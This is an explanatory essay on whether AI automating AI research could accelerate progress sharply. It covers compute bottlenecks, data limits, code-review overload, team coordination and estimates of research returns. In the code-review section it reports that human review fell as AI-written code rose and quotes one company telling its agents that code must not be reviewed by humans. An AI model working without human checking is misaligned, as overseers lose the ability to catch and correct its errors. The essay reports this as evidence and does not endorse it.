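Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic's R&D spending as mostly compute. If much of that compute goes to experiments, the 25 percent row in the table of thousandfold gains is more realistic for such a company than the 75 percent row. The split between experiments and researchers could change as AI workers take over research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments and only 5 to 10 percent to run its AI workers.

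Companies are also buying chips quickly, so experiment compute is not fixed. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Suppose experiment compute quadruples while labour rises a thousandfold. With σ at 0.5 and equal cost shares, research output rises eightfold, compared with twofold if compute were fixed. Most of the eightfold rise would not have happened without the extra chips, so it would be wrong to credit all of it to AI workers.

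Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a similar criticism of an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR attributed about 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong reason to give them more compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half.

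Tadepalli illustrates the argument with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46 percent, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Because σ equals 1 in this formula, progress has no ceiling, and a thousandfold rise in labour alone would speed it up 45-fold. Tadepalli says his conclusion does not depend on this particular formula, but the forecast for very large increases in labour does.

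### Getting more from the same chips

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a company with a fixed number of chips could still do more useful experiments. His replies to the compute objection can be read as ways to raise E in the formula without buying hardware. With σ at 0.5 and equal shares, a tenfold rise in E and a thousandfold rise in labour would raise research output about 20-fold, compared with twofold if E stayed the same.

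Researchers could run smaller experiments. If results from models a thousandth the size of the largest ones carry over reliably, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-scale run. AI companies already rely on small tests, so this helps only if better researchers can learn from even smaller ones. Reducing the necessary size from a thousandth to a ten-thousandth would provide the tenfold gain.

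Researchers could also waste less compute on failed experiments by discarding weak ideas before testing them, catching programming errors before a run starts and stopping unpromising runs early. Suppose one experiment in 20 now leads to an improvement. Perfect judgement would produce 20 times as many improvements from the same compute, but any further gain would require larger improvements.

Current AI systems may not help much with such choices. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's research staff still think they are better than AI at picking promising directions, though one of them was not at all confident that this advantage would last.

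Finally, better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. If a company discovers how to train a model of a given ability with a tenth of the compute, it can run ten times as many experiments on models of that ability. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same discovery also makes the company's final training runs more powerful, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson's reply therefore works if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability, but not if they have to test each new generation of ideas on the newest models.

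Some improvements may show their value only at large scale. Suppose a new method reduces the compute needed for the largest training runs by a factor of eight, and that this factor halves with each tenfold decrease in the size of the run. At a thousandth of the largest size, the method saves nothing, and a company that tested it only at that scale would abandon it.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of this pattern in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team tested key innovations from that period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They attributed most of the estimated gain to improvements that matter more at larger scale, above all the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to transformers,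 the design behind today's language models.

This result counts against the expectation of rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips. If much of the past improvement came from combining new algorithms with ever larger training runs, the same algorithms would have achieved far less had the runs stayed small. The result also suggests that small tests could be most likely to understate the value of the most important ideas.

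But Gundlach and colleagues found the difference between LSTMs and transformers without enormous training runs. They trained both designs at several modest sizes, saw the gap widen as the models grew, and extrapolated. A good researcher could look for such trends instead of judging an idea by its result at a single size. Gundlach and colleagues also found little dependence on scale for many of the other innovations they examined. The risk that small tests will mislead seems to be concentrated in a few very important ideas, and one dominant example in eleven years is not enough to judge how often such ideas appear.

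An episode at OpenAI shows that researchers can quickly redirect compute. In August 2026, the company tightened security around GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2 percent the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. The company did not report how much they learned from those experiments, so the episode does not show whether work on other models is a good substitute for work on the most capable one.

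### What OpenAI's researchers would give up for AI agents

In November 2026, OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It includes a survey in which, according to the iXBT article, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their access to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, alternatively, 40 percent of its headcount.

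These answers are some evidence against a σ of zero, which would mean that labour and experiments had to be combined in fixed proportions. If a team had the right amount of each, extra labour from agents would then be useless and losing 30 percent of the compute would cut output by 30 percent, so researchers who believed this would not make the trade.

However, one cannot use the answers to choose between the other values. Suppose agents simply multiply everyone's labour, and both median answers describe the same typical researcher. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its people does as well as a full team without agents, the agents must make each person about 1.67 times as productive. For each σ, one can then calculate the cost share of compute that would make the 30 percent answer correct. The last column of the table shows how far labour would have to rise to make up for losing 60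 percent of compute.

| σ | Compute share that fits both answers | Rise in labour that offsets a 60% loss of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | No rise is enough |
| 1 | 59% | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 64% | 2.7 times |

All three compute shares are plausible, so the survey fits strong bottlenecks and easy substitution about equally well. The cases differ sharply only for larger losses of compute. OpenAI could learn more by asking its staff how good agents would have to be to make up for losing 60 or 80 percent of their compute, although such questions might be hard to answer.

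The trade was also hypothetical. A single team that lost compute could still use other teams' results, which would not be possible if the whole company lost 30 percent. Three months is too short for a team to redesign its research around smaller experiments, so its members might give up more compute over a longer period. Their answers may also depend on whether they counted the chips that run the agents as part of their team's compute. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

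A question about trade-offs has one advantage over asking people how much faster they work, which is that someone deciding how much compute to give up has to think about what the agents are worth to the research. METR (2026), in a survey of technical workers, distinguishes the speed that AI adds from the value it adds. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time, even though the project hardly needed one. The answer to the trade-off question is still a guess about how the team would perform in conditions it has not experienced.

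Records of what researchers actually do have a different weakness, which is that they may not show why activity changed. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August 2026 since its records began in January 2025. Use of coding agents had risen over that time, but so had the company's compute, and either could explain the increase. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to compare teams that gained only compute with teams that gained only better agents.

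## Data, checking and coordination

A company with all the chips it wanted could still run out of data for its AI systems to learn from. Its AI might also produce results faster than the staff could check them or decide which were worth pursuing. These problems can slow even research done entirely on computers.

### What reasoning cannot supply

Reasoning can show where two theories make different predictions, but if both fit all existing measurements, someone has to take a new measurement to find out which is right. For example, an AI system that had read all of pharmacology might list ten plausible reasons why a drug damages some patients' livers. If no existing measurement distinguishes between them, more reasoning will not identify the correct explanation.

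A similar limit applies when a language model learns from its own writing. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) contrasts this closed loop with cases where something outside the model determines whether it succeeded. A model can run an experiment and get a measurement from the world, or rewrite a program to make it faster and time the result on a trusted benchmark. In a formal game, the rules determine who won, so a system can improve by playing against itself.

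Results on training with AI-written ("synthetic") data fit this picture. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), models deteriorate if each new generation is trained only on synthetic data. They stay stable if developers add synthetic data to the original human data, though one estimate in the survey is that the synthetic part must be considerably smaller than the human part. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the training that leads to deterioration as "naive", and AI companies don't have to train on everything their models write.

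### Whether data will slow AI's own improvement

An article on the news site Transformer, *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, sets out the two sides of this dispute. Optimists such as Tom Davidson expect AI companies to generate most of the data they need. In mathematics and coding, checking an answer is easier than finding one, so a company can have its AI attempt a huge number of problems and train the next model only on the solutions that pass. Companies also build training environments, simulated worlds where an AI attempts tasks and receives rewards. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours through this kind of practice.

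Davidson also expects AI to learn more from each example. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed, so it must be possible to learn much more efficiently than they did. The teenager has also spent 16 years watching the world, however, so the comparison overstates people's advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an argument that most progress in algorithms is "data-augmenting", meaning it has the same effect as adding data. If an algorithm learns ten times as much from each example, a company needs a tenth as many examples.

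But better algorithms cannot extract information that nobody has recorded. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, argues that this is the real problem. Much of what an AI researcher needs to know, such as how to run an enormous computing cluster or coordinate dozens of projects, exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks that it would take months to collect enough recordings and that the first attempt to train on them would fail. He expects such delays to add several years to an intelligence explosion.

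Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says the work depends heavily on scarce human experts and that rushing it produces "slop". To overcome these limits, AI developers buy billions of dollars' worth of data a year and, by some guesses, use around 20 percent of their compute to generate data.

The disagreement depends partly on how much AI must learn before it can speed up its own development. An AI that improves training algorithms doesn't need to know how to run TSMC. It can get much of its data by running machine-learning experiments, although these use scarce compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the data constraint varies substantially between fields, and that biology relies more on slow, noisy or costly feedback from the real world. Reed's argument is therefore strongest for AI's spread into physical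 and organisational work, and weaker for coding, where a computer can often check whether an attempt succeeded.

### A company that doubled its output of code

Software also has the best evidence on what happens when AI makes it much easier to produce work that somebody then has to check. Developers usually submit changes as "pull requests", which colleagues review before merging them into the main program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year.

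*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at this company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
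| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

AI may have caused only part of the increase. By comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and removing changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by 46 percent. Other methods give average increases of 14 to 42 percent. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The extra output seems to reflect real work, since the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the additional pull requests included more new features and bug fixes.

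The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold. These figures imply that the number of pull requests receiving a written human comment rose only about 1.7-fold, so each reviewer was doing little more careful checking than before. If the company had insisted on comments for the same share of pull requests, its total output at that rate of checking could also have risen only about 1.7-fold. Output rose more than that because the company let reviewers approve more changes without comment and gave much of the checking to AI.

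The measured quality of the code did not fall. Developers undid about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This gives some support to the view that AI will relieve the bottleneck it creates. But He and colleagues could not measure security flaws, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company could also undo a bad change easily, unlike a faulty chip or a failed clinical trial.

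*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a split between developers who see human review as the obstacle to faster software development and those who want people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code turns into finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who was active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

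| Measure of output | Multiple after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to the need for people to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. On Jones's scale this is a θ of −3, a much stronger bottleneck than his usual −1. If research as a whole had that value and non-labour inputs took a third of spending, perfect machines could make it only 1.7 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over about 73 percent of human tasks, instead of 53 percent.

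However, this σ describes stages of software production and may not apply to research tasks. Measurement could also explain some of the decline, since AI may write more lines than a person would for the same purpose, and a release may now contain more improvements than it used to. Developers also had little time to reorganise around the newest agents. The estimate is good evidence that bottlenecks were strong in software between 2022 and 2026, but those bottlenecks could weaken as companies change how they work.

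Demirer and colleagues found that more of the gain was lost after release. New apps became more common across the four major app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the new apps were poor or people were slow to find good ones. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate a much smaller effect even on coding activity. AI was writing about 29 percent of Python functions in the United States, but they calculate that it raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 percent.

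### A chip-design example

*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) uses a hypothetical chip-design project to show why generating designs faster can do little to speed up the whole project. The project takes 100 units of time: 20 to write the design, 10 for coordination and review, and 70 to verify that the design works. If AI makes the writing 20 times faster, the writing takes 1 unit and the project takes 81, which makes the project about 1.235 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the project would be only 1.25 times as fast.

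Reducing verification time would help much more. Suppose that three quarters of the earlier tests and proofs remain valid after a design change, and that tracking them takes 4 units. Verification falls from 70 units to 17.5, and with the faster writing the project takes 32.5 units, about a third of the original time. Even without AI writing, reusing these results would make the project 1.94 times as fast. But a one-line change can alter the timing of signals across a whole chip. The engineers would then have to repeat all the tests, and the tracking would add time without saving any.

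Wang chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them. He also warns that designs that are easy to produce can overwhelm the people and tools that test them. If ten engineers each take two days to check a design, they can check five a day. If an AI submits eight a day, the backlog grows by three a day, so the team needs a quick way to reject weak designs before they join the queue.

### How much of the checking AI can do

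Mathematics is the most favourable case. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language, with every step explicit. A program called a proof assistant can then check that each step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to trust the author. DeepMind's AlphaProof produces proofs of this kind, so it can make very many attempts without using a human checker's time.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended and whether it was worth proving. In chip design, a requirement to "preserve throughput" could refer to a steady flow of data or to the average rate during bursts. Wang points out that an AI might choose the wrong meaning and use it for both the circuit and its tests, so the circuit would pass every test without meeting the intended requirement.

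AI reviewers can share the author's mistakes in the same way. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10 percent of its work and an AI reviewer catches 90 percent of them. If the two make unrelated mistakes, errors remain in 1 percent of the work. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both share, the reviewer catches none of those and 90 percent of the rest, so errors remain in 5.5 percent. Adding a second reviewer with the same misunderstanding reduces this only to 5.05 percent. Tests that someone else wrote, or real-world measurements, would be more useful than another copy of the reviewer.

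Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that human effort will keep growing in proportion to the size of a project unless AI can do the whole job. His model treats a project as a list of decisions. People have to inspect a fixed fraction of the AI's work and explain what they want whenever the AI cannot guess it. Machine-checkable results can remove the need for inspection, but people still have to explain what they want.

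Liang's result that human effort grows in proportion to a project's size is still compatible with a very large speed-up. In one of Liang's simulations, people spend 1.05 units of effort per decision if the AI can guess none of their intentions, and 0.06 if it can guess 99 percent of them. A project twice as large takes twice the human effort in either case, but at 99 percent people get 17.5 times as much done per unit of effort.

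Most research is harder to check than formal mathematics but doesn't depend entirely on expert judgment. A machine-learning company with enough compute can measure whether a new method improves a model, but no program can certify that an economics study has isolated a cause.

### Four stages of discovery

Economists have also tried to identify which stages of research will still need people. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide discovery into generating questions, ideas and designs, and then testing. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, applies these stages to two industries.

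| Stage | Drugs | Computer chips |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which disease target to pursue | What performance the chip needs |
| Idea | Which mechanism might treat the disease | Which architecture to use |
| Design | Which molecule to make | How to lay out and connect the circuits |
| Testing | Clinical trials | Fabrication and reliability tests |

Oettl thinks AI currently helps most with design, where there are too many possibilities to try them all, the goal is clear, and there is enough data or a good simulation. AI can now lay out a chip's circuits in hours instead of months, but companies still have to choose the right architecture and manufacture the chip. Software is different because testing is digital too, so an AI can go through all four stages thousands of times.

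Agrawal and colleagues calculate research productivity by multiplying the productivities of the four stages, so a tenfold improvement in design makes research ten times as productive even if testing stays the same. The gain from improving one stage has no ceiling. Jones's harmonic average, with equal weights, would make research only 1.29 times as productive at fixed effort. Agrawal and colleagues do warn that a bottleneck at any stage can lower the total, but the caution in *AI in Science* comes mainly from its assumptions about how much AI can improve each stage.

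Agrawal and colleagues' central assumption is that some stages will continue to need human judgment, the ability to assess what facts and possibilities mean in practice and whether they are good or bad. A scientist uses judgment to guess at an explanation for a surprising result, or to weigh conflicting goals when there is little data. Agrawal and colleagues expect judgment to remain hard for AI for perhaps ten years, but they do not rule out that AI will eventually match people.

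Oettl supports the case with a test, proposed by DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, of whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive Einstein's general theory of relativity. Oettl said in April 2026 that current AI could not. But almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, so the test is weak evidence of whether AI has the everyday judgment that most research needs. AI agents' performance on ordinary open-ended projects would be better evidence.

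### More papers without more progress

If judgment and attention are scarce, more research output may not mean more progress. In the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe a "production-progress paradox": the number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress by the available measures stayed constant or slowed. They liken using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

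Kapoor and Narayanan take some of their evidence from Nobel Prizes. In 1970, 90 percent of prize-winning discoveries were less than 20 years old, compared with 50 percent in 2015. This could mean that great discoveries have become rarer or that committees take longer to recognise them. Another measure uses citations to identify "disruptive" papers, but AlphaFold is not disruptive by this measure. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that each measure has weaknesses and rely on the general agreement among them.

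The figures show that counting papers is a bad way to measure progress, but they do not establish that AI will make things worse. If discoveries are simply getting harder to make, as a φ below 1 implies, science needs more research, and AI could help supply it. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt this explanation because scientists have often declared a field nearly finished just before a revolution. They put more weight on problems in how science works, including reliance on flawed theories and the need for human understanding. If those problems are the bottleneck, many more AI-assisted papers could take up the attention scientists need to deal with them.

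Recent studies give some support to the worry about quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that scientists who started using language models to draft manuscripts produced 23.7 to 89.3 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among AI-assisted manuscripts it was a sign of a weaker one. So editors and reviewers have lost a quick way to identify weak work while they are receiving more of it.

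Other economists have challenged the productivity result. A reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), addresses a possible bias called stopping-time selection. This can arise if researchers date a scientist's adoption of AI from the first paper that shows signs of it. A scientist in a productive period is more likely to publish such a paper, so AI may appear to cause a rise in output that was already under way.

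AI's effect on the breadth of science is also uncertain. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users cited more diverse work. But according to Oettl, a study of 41 million natural-science papers by Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent and that follow-on engagement between scientists fell by 22 percent. Both findings can be true if scientists read more widely but more of them choose the same topics. In Hao's study, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received 4.8 times as many citations, though successful scientists may have been more likely to adopt it.

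*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) concludes that language models have had a limited effect on science overall. It analyses the language, topics and connections of about 2.5 million papers in computer science, mathematics, physics, health and the life sciences. The papers date from 2015 to 2025, so the analysis does not cover the effects of more recent AI agents.

### The burden of knowledge and smaller teams

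AI could also make research easier to coordinate. Jones's "burden of knowledge" makes coordination necessary, because projects need more specialists as expertise narrows. The Wright brothers designed an aeroplane as a pair, but Jones says designing and manufacturing a modern jet engine draws on 30 PhD disciplines.

Jones also cites *The Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, by Hill and colleagues, which found that papers and patents have less impact the further their authors move from their previous work. This penalty has grown since the 1970s. Language models are trained on text from across fields, so Jones expects them to replace some collaborators and make teams smaller.

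Suppose a project involves 100 weeks of work, and each team member adds one week of coordination to the schedule. The fastest team has ten people and takes 20 weeks, half of them spent on coordination. If AI reduces the work to 25 weeks, the fastest team has five people and takes 10 weeks. The project uses a quarter as much staff time but finishes only twice as fast.

If AI also cut the coordination time to a quarter of a week per person, the fastest team would have ten people again, and the project would take 5 weeks. AI can shrink teams by doing their work or let them grow by making it easier to work together, so smaller teams are not a reliable sign that coordination has become easier. *Return of the solo author* (2026) notes that different accounts of AI's role predict opposite effects on team size.

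The evidence on team size is mixed too. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) cites a rebound in single-author papers, but also a shift of AI-related resources towards larger teams. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) examined papers in the journal PLOS ONE. In 2022, teams had about 6.5 authors whether or not the first author was a native English speaker. After that, teams whose first author was not a native speaker became smaller. AI may have replaced colleagues who helped with English, which would save effort but would not relieve the burden of knowledge.

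*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) comes closer to testing Jones's idea. It suggests that scientists may be combining knowledge from several fields while relying less on collaborators from those fields. This change could have drawbacks. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in a theoretical model, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, that AI can speed up discovery by summarising what is known but also slow it by filtering out details that would later have proved valuable. Jones adds that AI's mistakes are especially hard to spot outside one's own expertise. A biologist who uses AI instead of working with a statistician may still need one to check the analysis.

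## The case that research could accelerate sharply

Slow experiments, scarce chips and overloaded reviewers may be only temporary limits on research. People who expect a sharp acceleration think that AI could take over the remaining human tasks, that innovators will concentrate on whatever is slowing progress, and that AI research will keep producing AI systems that are better at research.

### Automating the last tasks

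In Jones's model, the ceiling on the speed-up disappears once people have no research tasks left. Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, including senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI research could reach this point within a few years. In 2023, the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take experts a few seconds, but they can now complete ones that take hours or days. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to do months-long projects by mid-2028.

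AI research is also an unusually good candidate for automation. Most of it happens on computers, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own work in detail and have a strong commercial reason to automate it. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. With full automation, efficiency gains at the current pace would enlarge the AI workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

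However, the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 15 of 25 AI researchers distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with ideas, and often expected the latter to be harder for AI. One pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which ideas are valuable, so AI may have few reliable examples to learn from.

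AI appears to be improving at such choices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, cites an Anthropic test of research decisions. The company's Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. But good individual decisions don't prove that AI can direct a project for months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. Full automation would remove only the human bottleneck, since AI systems would still need chips for experiments and time for training runs.

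### Innovation aimed at bottlenecks

Dominic Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that economists' models underestimate how hard companies will work to remove bottlenecks. His example is a paper by Charles I. Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which suggests that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In their model, new ideas raise productivity on all tasks, whereas Coey expects strong economic incentives to direct innovation toward the tasks that hold production back.

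A project with two equally weighted tasks shows how strong these incentives can be. If productivity is 10 on one task and 1 on the other, the harmonic mean is 1.82. Doubling productivity on the fast task raises the mean by 5 percent, while doubling it on the slow task raises the mean by 83 percent. A company that could improve either task would choose the slow one unless progress there was far more expensive.

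Coey also thinks AI may change quantities that the models treat as fixed. By helping scientists find and combine earlier work, it could raise φ, so that past progress makes further progress easier. Companies could build digital workers much faster than the human workforce grows. People often work with AI on the same task, so better AI could also speed up the tasks that people keep. Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model on more than 40 years of data, and Coey doubts that this gives enough weight to the last three to five years.

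However, strong incentives do not guarantee success. Drug companies have long had good reason to shorten clinical trials, yet a successful drug still takes nearly ten years to develop. Innovation may help most with neglected problems and least with biological delays. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions to a model is "vastly easier" than building them. He gives a good reason to expect bottlenecks to weaken but does not estimate how quickly.

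AI may also be most useful for innovation on tasks that were not bottlenecks. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only to a certain height. If two algorithms each use half of the computing power in a training run and AI improves only one of them, training can never become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models faster to run, and less in designing new kinds of model.

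### The feedback condition

Unlike most research, AI research makes a product that can do the next round of work. People call this recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) notes that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research and how much more research the next improvement needs.

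Economists combine these effects in a number called r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If efficiency means the work AI does per chip, doubling it also doubles the AI workforce that a fixed stock of chips can run.

Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. Each time its cumulative research doubles, the company replaces its AI workers with a more efficient version. The first doubling takes 12 months. The last three columns of the table show the size of the AI workforce in each round, with its length in brackets.

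| Round | Research needed | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (12 months) | 1 (12 months) | 1 (12 months) |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 (17 months) | 2 (12 months) | 2.8 (8.5 months) |
| 3 | 4 | 2 (24 months) | 4 (12 months) | 8 (6 months) |

The second column shows diminishing returns, since each round needs twice as much research as the last to multiply efficiency by the same amount. When r is 1.5, the workforce grows 2.8-fold per round, faster than the research required, so each round takes less time. When r is 1, the two grow at the same rate and progress continues at a steady pace. When r is 0.5, AI still improves, but each round takes longer.

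In the notation of Jones's model, r equals 1/(1 − φ), so the threshold of r = 1 corresponds to φ = 0. If research effort stayed constant, growth would accelerate only if φ were above 1, which is far from what economists usually find. The feedback loop lowers that threshold to 0 because each advance also enlarges the workforce. An outcome can therefore be getting harder to improve in the ordinary sense, with φ between 0 and 1, and still accelerate once AI does the research.

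If the rounds with r at 1.5 kept shrinking in the same way, infinitely many would fit into 41 months. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite at a particular date unless the time each trip around the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Training runs can take three months or more. If they never got shorter, a growing AI workforce could still achieve more in each generation, so progress could keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite.

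The threshold also rises if experiments need scarce chips. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone less than doubles progress, so r would have to exceed about 1.8 for progress to accelerate, unless better software also allowed more experiments on the same chips.

### Estimates from past progress

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) estimated r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They compared the speed of software progress in several areas of computer science with growth in the number of researchers. If efficiency doubled every year while the number of researchers doubled every two years, for example, r would be 2. Their estimates run from 1 to 4. Tadepalli lists other published estimates alongside his own:

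| What researchers measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

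The evidence that r is above 1 is weak, though. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The estimates also mostly compare progress with the number of researchers, although those researchers had more computing power every year. If extra experiments produced much of the progress, r would be lower for a growing workforce on a fixed stock of chips. Few independent groups have contributed to this literature, and Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues.

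### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli replaces the single condition with two. A self-sustaining acceleration needs returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability, because the tasks that humans still do limit the gain from cheaper AI, and a fixed stock of chips limits the gain from automating more tasks.

He estimates efficiency returns at 1.07, barely over the threshold. The work AI does per unit of computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

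For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system succeeds at in half of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. If people now did half the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20 percent, and a second would reduce it to 8 percent. After removing the part of the trend that came from larger training runs, he estimates capability returns at 3.45.

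People always have some tasks left in this model, but progress can still explode if their share of the work shrinks fast enough. The strength of bottlenecks, which matters a great deal in Jones's forecasts, matters less here. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If σ were 0.5, which corresponds to Jones's usual θ of −1, the capability returns would be about 2.7. Even if research needed its tasks in fixed proportions, the returns would be about 1.35, which is still enough for an explosion as long as AI kept taking over the remaining tasks at this pace.

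To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges based on published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He does not treat the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are poor and he chose the ranges to span the evidence.

Efficiency growth matters most to the result. Both conditions held in 85 percent of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth. One of Tadepalli's sources implies that AI becomes 3.2 times as efficient each year. Another, which counts only improvements that help equally at any scale, implies a gain of about 9 percent a year. Used alone, the first source would give an efficiency return of 1.36, and the second would give 0.10.

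Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and limits on training compute. The 49 percent therefore applies only if neither holds research back, and a fuller model might well give a lower figure. But the model may understate the effect of AI that chooses research directions better than the best human researchers. It treats this only as a gain in efficiency at one task, when it might speed up everything else.

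### Feedback through chips and revenue

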